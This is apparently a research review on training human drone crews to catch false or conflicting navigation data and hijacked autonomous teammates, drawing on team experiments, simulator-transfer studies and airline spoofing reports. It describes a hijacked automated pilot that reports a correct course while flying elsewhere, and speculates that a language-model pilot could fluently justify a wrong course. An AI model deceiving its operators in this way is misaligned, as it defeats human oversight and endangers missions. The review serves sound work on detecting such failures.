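Johnson and colleagues tried to make use of this effect. They recruited 60 people aged 18 to 33 from around the university and formed 30 teams, each with two participants and the scripted pilot. Before designing the training, they had compared the three most effective and three least effective teams in a previous experiment. Teams overcame equipment failures by promptly sharing what was on their own screens, but they had to keep trying to contact the pilot to overcome the pilot's failures.

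Every team worked through half an hour of slides and a 40-minute practice mission. Ten teams received each version:

- **Control training** covered the controls, the roles and the basic sequence for taking a photograph.
- **Coordination training** added slides on what each teammate could see, and encouraged participants to share essential information. During practice, the pilot waited only 20 seconds, instead of 60, before sending or requesting information needed for a photograph.
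- **Calibration training** warned participants that the pilot was still in development, made mistakes and required persistence. During practice, the pilot was slow to respond, and a researcher prompted the participants to send their message again.

The researchers expected coordination training to help with equipment failures and calibration training to help with the pilot's failures. Each team then flew five 40-minute missions with 11 to 13 targets. The first had no failures, and the others included these:

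| Mission | Equipment failure | Pilot failure |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The photographer loses the flight data | The pilot keeps asking for information it has already received |
| 3 | The pilot loses its flight data | The pilot uses the wrong speed and altitude for the target |
| 4 | The photographer cannot send messages to the pilot | None, apart from a mixed failure that the analysis left out |
| 5 | All six screens shut down and restart, one after another | A hijacked pilot flies to an enemy waypoint while reporting the correct course |

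Teams had ten minutes to deal with the hijack. They had to tell an outside intelligence contact where the drone was really heading, get it back on course and take a good photograph. As with the reservoir, the pilot's messages looked normal, so teams had to compare them with what the drone was doing.

### Who speaks before being asked

To measure how well teams shared information, Johnson and colleagues used the anticipation ratio:

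anticipation ratio = information sent / information requested

Two observers counted the messages during each mission. Status updates, suggestions and plans counted as information sent. Questions about a teammate's status and repeated requests counted as information requested.

If a crew sends information 30 times in a mission and requests it 20 times, its ratio is 30/20, or 1.5. If it sends information 36 times and requests it 12 times after training, the ratio doubles to 3. The crew exchanges about as many messages as before, but people more often receive the information they need without having to ask, which is how the planner needs to receive it from the camera operator.

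The ratio can also rise without anyone sharing more information. If the crew still sends information 30 times but asks only ten questions, the ratio is again 3. The ratio also doesn't measure accuracy, because a false status update still counts as information sent. During a hijack, a photographer who becomes suspicious and repeatedly asks the pilot to confirm its destination would be doing something useful but would lower the ratio. An instructor should therefore read the messages as well as count them.

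### Results that reversed the predictions

Coordination training helped teams overcome the pilot's failures but not equipment failures. Calibration training helped with neither. In the table, p is the probability that a difference at least as large as the one observed would occur if the training had no effect.

| Measure | Coordination compared with control | Calibration compared with control |
|---|---|---|
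| Overcoming the pilot's failures | Better (p = .024) | No demonstrated benefit |
| Overcoming equipment failures | No significant difference among the three groups (p = .853) | Same test |
| Efficiency in photographing targets | Better (p = .007) | No significant difference (p = .173) |
| Anticipation ratio | Higher (p = .030) | No significant difference (p = .517) |
| Agreement with "I trusted the pilot" after the last mission | No significant difference (p = .164) | Higher (p = .002) |

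Johnson and colleagues suggest an explanation for the first two rows. When the pilot misunderstood a message, the team mostly had to resend the usual information promptly and accurately, which is close to what they had practised in coordination training. Equipment failures required something new. For instance, a photographer who could not message the pilot had to go through the navigator. In their view, the training had made teams quicker at their routine but had given them no experience of departing from it. This is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the results, so it needs a separate experiment.

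Calibration training may have failed to improve performance because only the pilot could control the drone's flight. A team that correctly doubted the pilot still had to use it or give up. Knowing when to trust the pilot would be more useful to an operator who could take manual control or send another drone.

It is also unclear how well judged the teams' trust was. Teams with calibration training trusted the pilot about as much after the fifth mission as after the first. They may have expected mistakes and so seen no reason to change their minds. But they answered the last questionnaire straight after the mission with the hijack, so steady trust could also mean that a team had not noticed the hijack. The groups did not differ significantly on a longer questionnaire, which had eight questions about the pilot's ability, integrity and goodwill.

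The hijack is the failure most like a false feed, but Johnson and colleagues do not report its results separately. They combine them with results for the two misunderstandings, which call for a different response. A team that persists will eventually get accurate information through to a confused pilot, but a team that keeps correcting a hijacked pilot loses time it should spend alerting someone else. *An Empirical Exploration of Resilience in Human-Autonomy Teams*, on an earlier experiment with the Arizona State station, also sets its hijack aside because it happened only once. The benefit of coordination training therefore applies to pilot failures as a group, and may or may not extend to a teammate that sends believable false reports.

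Even the evidence for the general benefit is weaker than p = .024 suggests. The researchers tested the two types of failure separately, which made a chance difference more likely. The overall test for the pilot's failures gave p = .036, and doubling this to correct for two tests gives .072, above the usual limit of .05. The efficiency test also appears to treat each target as independent, although a team that is quick at one target will tend to be quick at the next. The experiment is well worth repeating, but the finding is a weak basis for redesigning a course.

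### Disrupting the routine on purpose

Teams that know only one way of working may be unable to cope when equipment fails, so an instructor can make them practise several. In perturbation training, the instructor disrupts a team's normal communication while its members are still learning the task. *Understanding and Modeling Teams As Dynamical Systems* gives the example of unexpectedly cutting a communication link. Everyone has to adjust, including people who were not using the link. If the photographer can no longer reach the pilot, the navigator has to relay messages about altitude and shutter speed as well as plan the route.

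Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010), in *Training adaptive teams*, compared this method with two older ones. Cross-training aims to build shared knowledge, for example by teaching team members about each other's roles. Procedural training, the more traditional approach, has a team practise a set way of doing the task. The researchers divided 26 teams among the three methods and had each team fly nine missions with a simulated drone. Three of the missions tested how well teams adapted to new situations.

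Teams with perturbation training significantly outperformed the others in two of the three tests. Teams with cross-training had the highest average score in the remaining test and learned more about how the team worked. Teams with procedural training adapted least well. With only eight or nine teams per method, the experiment moderately supports disrupting practice, and there is still a reasonable case for cross-training. The planner in the reservoir example might benefit from both. The planner would learn what the camera operator can and cannot see by spending an hour at the camera, and the crew would learn to find another route for the information if the link were cut during practice.

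These teams were all human. Johnson and colleagues recommend research that combines coordination and calibration training with the two methods from 2010. Lematta's own analysis of crews with a scripted pilot gives some indirect support for flexibility. Over ten missions with planted failures, the best-performing crews sent more messages with new content, or between new combinations of people, than middling crews did. But crews that were already good may have had more time to experiment.

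Perturbation training is limited as preparation for false information because it teaches people to get a message through whether or not it is true. A crew that reroutes its communications perfectly could spread a false position faster. An instructor should therefore use two kinds of run with the planner and camera operator. In one, every report is accurate but the camera operator cannot reach the agent for four minutes. In the other, all the links work but the agent reports the wrong course.

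The instructor can score the second run by timing how long the camera operator takes to report what appears in the video and how long the planner then takes to question the course. Suppose the reservoir appears in the video at 5:00, the camera operator mentions it at 5:20 and the planner questions the course at 8:00. The camera operator reported it promptly, but the planner took 2 minutes 40 seconds to see what it meant and needs practice in comparing reports with the map. If the camera operator had said nothing until 7:50 and the planner had reacted at once, the crew would have lost about the same time, but more map practice would not help because the delay was in the reporting.

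Unlike the scripted pilot at Arizona State, a real agent could also learn during these exercises. *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams* argues that researchers need to design the robot's learning algorithms together with the training method, so that the whole team can cope with new tasks. Each time learning substantially changes an agent, its human teammates may need to practise with it again, because their knowledge of how it behaves and fails will be out of date.

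### How far the Arizona State results reach

Participants at Arizona State were mostly young adults with no stated experience of drone work. They completed the training and all five missions in one session of about seven hours, so the results do not show whether the benefits last until the following week. Each group had only ten teams, and Johnson and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment may have missed some real effects.

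The five missions were also essentially identical apart from the planted failures, which came in the same order for every team. Teams became less likely to overcome equipment failures between the second and fourth missions. The researchers attribute this to the failures becoming more complex, but we don't know how difficult each would have been for a fresh team. Every team met the hijack last, after hours of practice with the pilot's ordinary mistakes, and a team that met it first might respond quite differently.

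The imitation pilot is harder to assess. Its script gave researchers control but limited it to a small range of messages. A crew could question a current language model much more freely. The model might provide useful details without being asked, and people might learn from it to do the same. It might also produce a fluent explanation for a wrong course, which the scripted pilot could not do.

### AI teammates and military crews

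More recent studies involve AI agents directly, but few of them test how to train the people who work with those agents. *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming* (2025), a review of the field, concludes that human-centred training "remains underexplored". *Model Cards for AI Teammates* (2025) does compare ways of preparing people for an AI teammate, including written documentation and direct practice with the agent. It examines how each affects their strategy, willingness to take risks and understanding of the agent. The study covers getting to know an agent, which is only part of learning to recover when the agent is wrong.

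People may still share less with an artificial teammate. *Perception of an AI Teammate in an Embodied Control Task* (2025) found that members of all-human teams spoke more often and for longer than people working with an AI agent that controlled thrust, including when the task became harder. The AI agent spoke more than its human teammates, so an agent that talks a lot does not ensure that people will too. The study suggests that reduced communication may have contributed to lower performance, but people who are struggling with a task may also have less attention to spare for talking.

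Two machines can also give conflicting information when both are working properly. *Human-Autonomy Teaming* (Andersson and Othman, 2026), a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, had 33 people watch simulations of a ground vehicle making a delivery while a drone scouted ahead. In half the cases, the drone's information conflicted with the vehicle's sensors. Participants were more likely to take control when the information conflicted, but they did not take significantly longer to decide. They continued to value the drone's view despite the conflicts.

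Because the drone was ahead of the vehicle, a road that was clear in its video might have a fallen tree across it when the vehicle arrived a few minutes later. Andersson and Othman propose showing the time difference between the two views, so that operators can tell an old observation from a contradictory one. A training exercise could include a mismatch with this innocent explanation. But the study tested individuals, so it does not show whether two people would share the information they needed to work out the cause.

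The University of Virginia report, *Human-Machine Team (HMT) Concepts for Resilient Autonomous Systems*, also describes an experiment in which pilots recruited at the Air Force Institute of Technology supervised a simulated surveillance drone with help from a Sentinel like the one Gay's officers used. After a cyber-attack, the pilots could make further checks and then choose among recovery options. Some options restored the drone more fully but took more time away from the mission. After each scenario, the pilots recorded their reasons and confidence.

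The researchers hypothesised that a pilot and the Sentinel together would choose better recoveries than either alone. They also proposed a Sentinel that takes account of the pilot's attitude to risk. This could help a pilot who habitually abandons missions too early, but two pilots might then get different advice about the same attack. Pilots in the same crew would need to know this before treating a disagreement between their Sentinels as evidence about the drone.

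US Army trials have used teams that more closely resemble real crews, though the trials were designed to measure trust and performance, not to compare training methods. In *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, Schaefer, Brewer and colleagues (2020) had 28 cadets work in pairs to operate a simulated armed ground robot. One cadet controlled its movement and the other its weapon, under a commander played by a retired Army gunnery expert. The pairs engaged five targets visible for 100 seconds each and five visible for 50. The researchers recorded questionnaires, heart rate, skin conductance, facial expressions and the time crews took to fire. They concluded that questionnaires and performance scores alone do not fully measure trust within a team.

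Most of the talk was the commander's instructions, so the researchers decided that several standard ways of analysing conversation would not suit these crews. The anticipation ratio would have the same problem, because a crew could score high just because its commander talks constantly, even while a cadet who has noticed something odd says nothing.

*Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, by Brewer, Baker and colleagues, describes soldiers who worked with armed robotic vehicles at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020, including in live-fire gunnery. The crews often achieved qualifying scores. The better crews spoke more formally and used more words about perception, such as seeing and hearing. This fits the idea that crews should report what they observe, but good crews may speak that way because they are experienced, so teaching the vocabulary might achieve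 little.

The soldiers had low to moderate trust in the automation. They did many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the automated functions, even after substantial training. Brewer and colleagues suggest this may be because the technology was new to the soldiers and still early in development. Their caution may have been justified, but soldiers who steer a vehicle themselves get little practice in noticing when its automation goes wrong.

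## Whether the training carries over to real operations

The soldiers at Fort Carson worked with real vehicles and live ammunition, but nobody compared them with soldiers who had trained differently. Their gunnery scores could therefore reflect the training, earlier experience or an easy range. To measure transfer of training, the effect of practice on how well people do the real task, researchers need a comparison group that did not have the practice. To test whether training with false feeds transfers, they also need a safe way to make a real vehicle report something untrue.

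### Four kinds of evidence

| Evidence that a course works | What it leaves open | What exists for operators of autonomous platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Trainees liked it | Whether they learned anything | Opinions, mostly about learning to fly |
| They improved in the simulator | Whether they learned the skill or just the simulator | Scores from practice and laboratory missions |
| They handled a new simulated failure | Whether they would manage with real equipment | A few experiments with drone crews, none of which isolates false feeds |
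| They did better with real equipment | How long the benefit lasts | Evidence on basic flying, none on false feeds |

No field study published by late 2026 appears to have compared trained and untrained operators while a real autonomous vehicle gave them false or conflicting information. Armed forces may have run such trials without publishing them.

Trainees' own ratings are a poor substitute for observing their behavior. Durieux and colleagues asked the Florida student pilots about GPS before their spoofed flights, and those who rated their understanding of its risks higher also tended to have more confidence in it (r = 0.71). A course could raise trainees' ratings of their own understanding without making them any more likely to check a position.

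Simulator scores can also be misleading if the practice covers the wrong part of the job. In *The Impact of Increasing Autonomy on Training Requirements* (Cummings, Huang and colleagues, 2019), people searched for targets with drones, either by examining the images themselves or with suggestions from a recognition program that was occasionally wrong. Novices who had practised the basic skills and then used the program misclassified more targets, which the researchers interpreted as a sign of automation bias. More experienced operators made significantly fewer mistakes when the program was wrong. Basic practice may have made the novices comfortable with the system without showing them how it fails.

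The best evidence with real drones comes from an Australian experiment with 81 students. Forty-two of them first flew six square patterns in a free desktop simulator, using the real drone's controller. All 81 then flew the same patterns outdoors with a 249-gram drone, trying to finish each one where they had started. The simulator group missed by an average of 1.00 m, about a third less than the others' 1.48 m. Much of the benefit came from having fewer very poor flyers, since the medians were closer, at 0.90 m and 1.09 m.

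The researchers could not assign students to the groups at random, and the simulator group had more practice in total. Still, the result makes it likely that low-cost simulation helps beginners control a drone. The result does not extend to supervisory control, because the students steered by hand and the drone was in front of them, where its actual behavior matched what they saw.

In *Evaluating Drone Operator Motor Skills*, Ruiz-Medina, Sungju and colleagues (2025) had ten licensed instructors fly a route and photograph targets inside buckets, in two simulators and in reality. Performance followed similar trends in all three settings. A school could use that result to predict how a pilot's handling will develop, but the experiment did not test whether simulator practice improved anyone's performance.

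### Real training time saved

For routine skills, a school can measure how much training on real equipment a simulator replaces. The transfer effectiveness ratio is

ratio = (H₀ − H₁) / S

H₀ is the number of hours trainees need on real equipment without the simulator, H₁ is the number they need after using it, and S is the number of hours they spend in it. If five simulator hours cut real training from 10 hours to 7, the ratio (H₀ − H₁)/S is (10 − 7)/5, or 0.6, which means each simulator hour saved on average 36 minutes of training with the real drone.

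The next five simulator hours will probably save less. If they cut real training only from 7 hours to 6, the ratio is 0.4 for all ten simulator hours but 0.2 for the last five. If a real hour costs £200 and a simulator hour £80, the first five simulator hours save £600 for £400 and the next five save £200 for £400. The ten hours break even overall, so a manager who looked only at the overall ratio would miss that the school should stop after five. Povenmire and Roscoe studied this hour-by-hour ratio with a trainer for light aircraft in *The Incremental Transfer Effectiveness of a Ground-Based General Aviation Trainer*.

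The ratio works for landing a drone, because every trainee must practise landing a real one until they can do it, but it is a poor measure of training to catch false positions. Most schools give trainees no practice with false positions on real drones, so H₀ is zero and there are no hours to save. The ratio would be zero even if a simulator course doubled the number of false positions that operators caught.

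A test of whether the training carries over should measure how often operators catch a false position that they had no reason to expect. Airline pilots in the experiments by Casner's and Landman's teams handled even practised emergencies worse when nobody had announced them. A school could stage false positions on real drones, but it could test each operator this way only once or twice, because after that they would know what to look for. Counting the hours trainees needed to become good at finding staged false positions would therefore mostly measure how well they find errors they expect.

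### How many operators a test needs

One yes-or-no answer per person is not much information, so a test of detection needs a lot of people. Let p₁ be the share of untrained operators who catch the fault and p₂ the share of trained ones. The number needed in each group is roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 1.96 comes from the usual 5% significance level. The 0.84 comes from asking for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a significant result if the training really has the assumed effect. If training raises detection from 60% to 80%, the formula gives 7.84 × (0.24 + 0.16) / 0.04, or about 80 people per group. Smaller studies would usually miss the improvement:

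| Operators in each group | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 10 | 17% |
| 20 | 29% |
| 40 | 52% |
| 80 | 81% |

A small study that finds a significant improvement is likely to overestimate it. With 20 operators per group, the difference must be at least about 28 percentage points to be statistically significant. If the true improvement is 20 points, a study that measured it exactly would report no significant effect.

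Small groups can still reveal very large effects, as in the Dutch experiment on varied practice, which had ten pilots in each group. Researchers can also learn more from each person by using finer measures than success or failure, such as time. Duke University's *Experimental Overview* describes a plan for an experiment of this kind, in which 36 people in three groups fly a drone into a damaged reactor building to read a control panel. They then hear an explosion and find that the route out has changed. The measures include the time they take to get in and out. The experiment would test whether people who have also learned to fly by hand cope better with the change than those who have learned only to set waypoints. However, it would not measure whether people notice on their own that something has happened, because the explosion alerts everyone.

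Each crew counts as one result, so a test comparing two groups of three-person crews needs about 80 crews per group, or 480 people in all.

### Upset recovery in a real aircraft

The nearest direct test of transfer for a rare failure involved crewed aircraft. In *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Low-Cost Simulator-Based Upset-Recovery Training*, a study for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), Rogers, Boquet and colleagues (2009) taught student pilots to recover from upsets. An upset is an unexpected attitude, such as a steep dive or inverted flight, that may lead to a loss of control. The students spent ten hours in the classroom and ten using Microsoft Flight Simulator on desktop computers. The researchers then took trained and untrained students up in a real aircraft. Each student closed their eyes while a safety pilot put the aircraft into an upset, then opened them and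 tried to recover.

In the first round, the 28 trained students handled the controls better in several ways than the 30 untrained students, but they did not lose less height. The researchers revised the course and tested 51 other students in a different aircraft, an aerobatic Super Decathlon. This table gives the average height lost in feet.

| Upset | Trained (25 students) | Untrained (26 students) | Best recovery seen while preparing safety pilots |
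|---|---|---|---|
| Nose low, upright | 565 | 728 | 220 |
| Nose low, inverted | 949 | 1,069 | 350 |
| Nose high, upright | 331 | 340 | Gained 50 |
| Nose high, inverted | 382 | 465 | Gained 30 |

The differences were statistically significant only in the two nose-low upsets. Trained students also began rolling the aircraft upright sooner in all four upsets. Twenty hours of teaching closed about a third of the gap between the untrained average and the best recovery in the upright dive, and about a sixth in the inverted dive.

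The averages for the inverted dive leave out the students who failed to recover. In that upset, the safety pilot had to take over from six of the 25 trained students and eight of the 26 untrained ones, a difference that could easily be due to chance. A study would need more than 600 people per group to detect a difference that small reliably. So the experiment shows that training improved the successful recoveries, but not that it prevented failures. The trained students also had more flying experience, 201 hours on average against 161, which may account for some of their advantage.

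Rogers and colleagues blame some of the remaining weakness on habit. Pilots who normally fly straight and level make small control movements, and under stress many of the students kept making them when the aircraft needed large ones. A drone operator might similarly order an automatic return whenever something looks wrong, even when the drone's reported position may be false. Such a habit may be hard to change in a short course because it has worked hundreds of times before.

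The simulator may have caused some of the trouble. If the real aircraft stalls while pulling out of a slow dive, the pilot needs to ease the stick forward only slightly. In the simulator, the pilot had to remove all the load from the wings for a second or two to recover, which wastes height. Rogers and colleagues saw a significant risk of negative training in this difference. The trained students' advantage in height was clearest in the fast dives, where the simulator behaved realistically.

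More expensive equipment did not clearly solve the problem. *An Experiment to Evaluate Transfer of Upset-Recovery Training* (Leland, Rogers and colleagues, 2009) reports on 25 more students who took the classroom course and spent five hours on the desktop simulator and five in a centrifuge that reproduces the forces of a real upset. They too did better than the untrained students, but the difference between them and the students who had used only desktop computers was much smaller. Two of the four authors worked for the centrifuge's manufacturer, but the company's interest is unlikely to explain this result, because the team had expected the centrifuge group to do best.

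Two older studies found no clear benefit from earlier training. Rogers and colleagues cite one in which five groups of airline pilots, with different amounts of upset training and aerobatic experience, performed about equally in a modified Learjet. In the other, practice in a desktop simulator made no measurable difference to students' aerobatics, but both they and the comparison group had five hours of lessons in a real aircraft before the test. Those lessons may have let the comparison group catch up, in which case the simulator could have reduced the time students needed in the aircraft without changing their final performance.

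The FAA experiment is only somewhat encouraging for drone supervisors. It shows that a cheap simulator can improve how people respond to a dangerous event they have never faced in reality. But the students knew that an upset was coming and could see it as soon as they opened their eyes. An operator who is given a false position first has to notice the problem, which the experiment did not test.

### Live trials under jamming

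Armed forces fly drones and other aircraft under real GPS interference, but usually to test the equipment. *Joint Global Positioning System Combat Effectiveness* summarises a five-year US programme of field tests that ended in 2004 and found possible weaknesses in weapon systems when GPS was degraded or unavailable. Such tests could have compared crews with different training, but that was not their purpose.

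The trials are also hard to arrange. Edwards Air Force Base's *DT NAVFEST tests Air Force systems in GPS denied environment* describes a 2019 event in California that was only the second of its kind. The organisers had to coordinate with many outside agencies because nearby communities might lose GPS. They invited two universities to another of these events on a trial basis. A safety engineer said in Edwards Air Force Base's *Defense academia test systems for GPS denial* that academic laboratories find live jamming data extremely difficult to get. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*, reports that most commercial firms also cannot get access to test areas with the conditions their products might face in the field.

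Live events for drone operators have so far tested skills other than handling conflicting information. At the Pentagon's first "Top Drone" school, military and industry operators flew first-person drones, which the pilot steers using a live camera view, around a course designed to test endurance and manoeuvring (Albon, 2025, *Pentagon stages first ‘Top Drone’ school for operators to hone skills*). A fast time around such a course is weak evidence of how the operator would judge a map that disagreed with the video.

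### How fast the skills fade

No published experiment appears to have followed drone operators for months after training with false feeds. An early review of flight trainers by Williges, Roscoe and Williges discusses retention as a measurement problem, alongside original learning and transfer. In the Berlin work on automation failures, the longest gap between training and test was a week.

The closest evidence is a survey of pilots who had taken upset training in the modified Learjet. They felt the course had greatly improved their ability to recover, but most could not recall various details of what it had taught. This suggests that a former trainee's confidence is a bad guide to when they need a refresher. The survey does not prove that they had lost the skill, because a pilot may be able to do something without being able to describe it.

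An operator of autonomous platforms may stop comparing the map with landmarks after six months in which the two always agreed, even while remembering exactly how to do it, much as the Berlin students came to trust a reliable aid. This may be a bigger problem than forgetting. If so, a refresher should include another undetected failure, because a lecture would only repeat what the operator already knows.

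How quickly the training fades could matter more than how good the original course was. As a hypothetical example, if a course raises detection from 60% to 80% and half the remaining gain disappears every three months, detection falls to 70% after three months and 65% after six. An operator who meets one false position at a random time in the two years after the course would have about a 64% chance of catching it, only slightly better than the 60% without the course. A refresher every three months that restored the full gain would raise the chance to about 74%. If half the gain lasted two years instead, the first course would be enough for most of that period. Nobody has the data to tell which assumption is closer to the truth, so a drone service can only guess how often to schedule refreshers.

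### What airline crews report

Airline crews now have plenty of experience with false navigation data. RTÉ, citing industry data, reported more than 430,000 jamming and spoofing incidents in 2024, affecting between 700 and 1,350 flights a day. Benoit Figuet, a researcher in Zurich, told ABC 17 News the figure was around 900 a day. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference* (2026) says some events have forced flights to change route or divert.

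EASA's *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations* (2026), a bulletin issued in July, gives the most detailed account of what crews have encountered. No cockpit alert distinguishes jamming from spoofing, and crews may take longer to recognise spoofing. Crews have received false terrain warnings to pull up during cruise, descent and landing, and some climbed steeply without coordinating with controllers. Terrain warnings also take priority over traffic warnings, so a crew responding to a false terrain warning might not hear a real warning about another aircraft.

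After an aircraft leaves an area of interference, it can still show a misleading position during its approach or be unable to use satellite navigation for the rest of the flight. Drone operators practice handling a similar problem in the intermittent version of the three-drone search, in which a lost position returns with an error.

Captain Ron Hay, president of the international pilots' federation IFALPA, told ABC 17 News that false warnings were becoming "normalized" and that pilots might lose trust in safety systems. His concern is consistent with the Oxford simulator study, in which many pilots switched off a system after repeated false alarms. In a survey by OPSGROUP, an association of people who work in flight operations, about 1,400 of almost 2,000 crew members rated their concern about spoofing as very high or extreme. These reports show that the problem is real and give instructors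 enough detail to build realistic exercises. Neither the survey nor Hay's account compares the performance of trained and untrained crews.

EASA nevertheless recommends regular training, especially for crews who fly in affected areas, and IFALPA (2026) asks airlines for both training and clear procedures. After 13 European governments called for immediate action in June 2025, EASA and EUROCONTROL published a joint plan, the *European Aviation Action Plan for Ensuring Safe Operations during GNSS Interferences* (2026). EASA's *Protecting the backbone of aviation* reports that, at a workshop on the plan, pilots and controllers described their encounters with interference and airlines explained how they were using procedures, training and new technology. The advice is sensible given the risk, but it is based on experience and expert judgement rather than a measured benefit.

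Counting incident reports would not show whether the training carries over, because crews can report only what they notice. Suppose spoofing affects 100 of an airline's flights in a month, and crews recognise and report it on 40. If a course raises this to 80, reports double although the interference has not changed. A manager who judged the course by the number of reports would conclude that it had made things worse.

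Recorded flight data would be more useful because they do not depend on whether the crew noticed the interference. EASA already advises airlines to search these data for jamming and spoofing. An airline that could not train all its pilots at once could choose the training order by lottery, then compare how long trained and untrained crews followed a false position. With 900 flights affected worldwide each day, a large airline might soon collect enough cases, though many would involve jamming that any crew would spot. Even a clear result would apply first to airline crews, not to remote operators.

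### Drone training in Ukraine

Ukrainian drone crews probably have more experience with hostile interference than any others. In *Of fiber-optics and FPVs* (Gosselin-Malo, 2025), a Ukrainian drone trainer describes a contest over radio frequencies in which each side tries to exploit the other's momentary weaknesses. A year-old course could therefore prepare operators for interference that the enemy no longer uses, so instructors who hear regularly from the front have an advantage.

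Much of this experience, however, concerns first-person drones, whose pilots steer by hand through the camera and see at once when jamming spoils the picture. A fibre-optic cable between pilot and drone avoids radio jamming. These pilots have to cope with missing information under great pressure. Their experience is less relevant to supervising a drone that flies itself and reports the wrong position with no sign of a fault.

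Ukraine's forces also train with simulators. RBC-Ukraine's *ЗСУ задіюють тренажери для навчання операторів дронів* (2026) attributes their growing role to the need for operators to acquire skills quickly. That is a good reason to use simulators in a war, but it concerns the supply of operators rather than how well they handle false data. Halldale's *Drone Warfare Simulator Now Training Ukrainian Troops* describes a simulator that uses Varjo headsets to train people to defend against drones, not to operate them.

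A school with more applicants than simulator places could allocate the places by lottery, then compare how both groups handle the same staged fault before they leave for the front. The lottery would not reduce the number of people the school trains on the simulator. This would be fairer than comparing the losses of units with and without simulator training. Those losses would not show whether the training helped, because the units that received it may also have newer drones, more experienced commanders or a quieter part of the front.

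### A study that could answer the question

A direct test is feasible with existing equipment. Suppose police, fire and military drone units together provide 200 operators. The researchers randomly assign half to a simulator course with false and conflicting feeds. The other half spend the same number of hours in the same simulator, practising ordinary searches and the complete loss of GPS. If the hours were unequal, any benefit might come from the extra practice, as it might have in the Australian experiment. If a fifth of each group leaves before the end, 80 operators remain in each.

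All of them agree beforehand that some live exercises over the following months may contain staged faults, without learning when or what kind. About a month after the course, each operator supervises a real drone in three ordinary search exercises, in random order:

- In one, the drone's reported position drifts by half a metre a second.
- In another, the position is correct but an alert says that it may be false, or an old map disagrees with the video.
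- In the remaining one, everything works.

A device such as PARALLAX could falsify the drone's position without transmitting anything. The drone would fly over empty ground, with an independent tracker and a safety pilot. Everyone involved would also need a phrase for ending the fault at once. US military jamming exercises already use the phrase "stop buzzer". RNT Foundation's *DoD Exercises Increasingly Jamming GPS, Interfering w/ Air Traffic* (2018) explains that it is an order to stop jamming immediately for safety reasons.

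The study would mainly measure the share of operators who stop relying on the false position and warn the search team before the error reaches 200 m, which takes 6 minutes 40 seconds. People who do not know which course each operator took would score the recordings and count how often operators abandon a search when the position is correct. With 80 operators per group and one misleading alert or map each, the study would probably detect a rise in unnecessary withdrawals from 10% to 27%, if there was one. Detecting a rise from 10% to 20% would take about 200 operators per group.

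Operators in the same unit will talk to each other, so the direction of the drift, the landmarks and the date would have to vary. Assigning whole units to one course or the other would reduce how much information passes between the two groups, but the study would then need more people for the same precision because colleagues tend to resemble each other.

Six months later, the researchers repeat the three exercises with a different fault, such as replayed video. If operators who missed the first false position are told about it right after the first test, they learn from it, which would blur the difference between the groups at the retest. Delaying the debrief avoids this but leaves operators at work without knowing what they missed. A unit could reasonably accept that in a quiet area but not where spoofing is common. Alternatively, the researchers could debrief everyone immediately and keep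 some operators from each group out of the first test, so that their first staged fault comes at six months.

If some of the training's benefit has faded, the retest also needs more people than the first test. If 70% of trained operators and 60% of the others catch the fault, a test with 80 operators per group has only about a 27% chance of a significant result. A reliable answer would require about 350 per group. Few services have that many drone operators, so several would have to use the same faults and scoring rules and pool their results.
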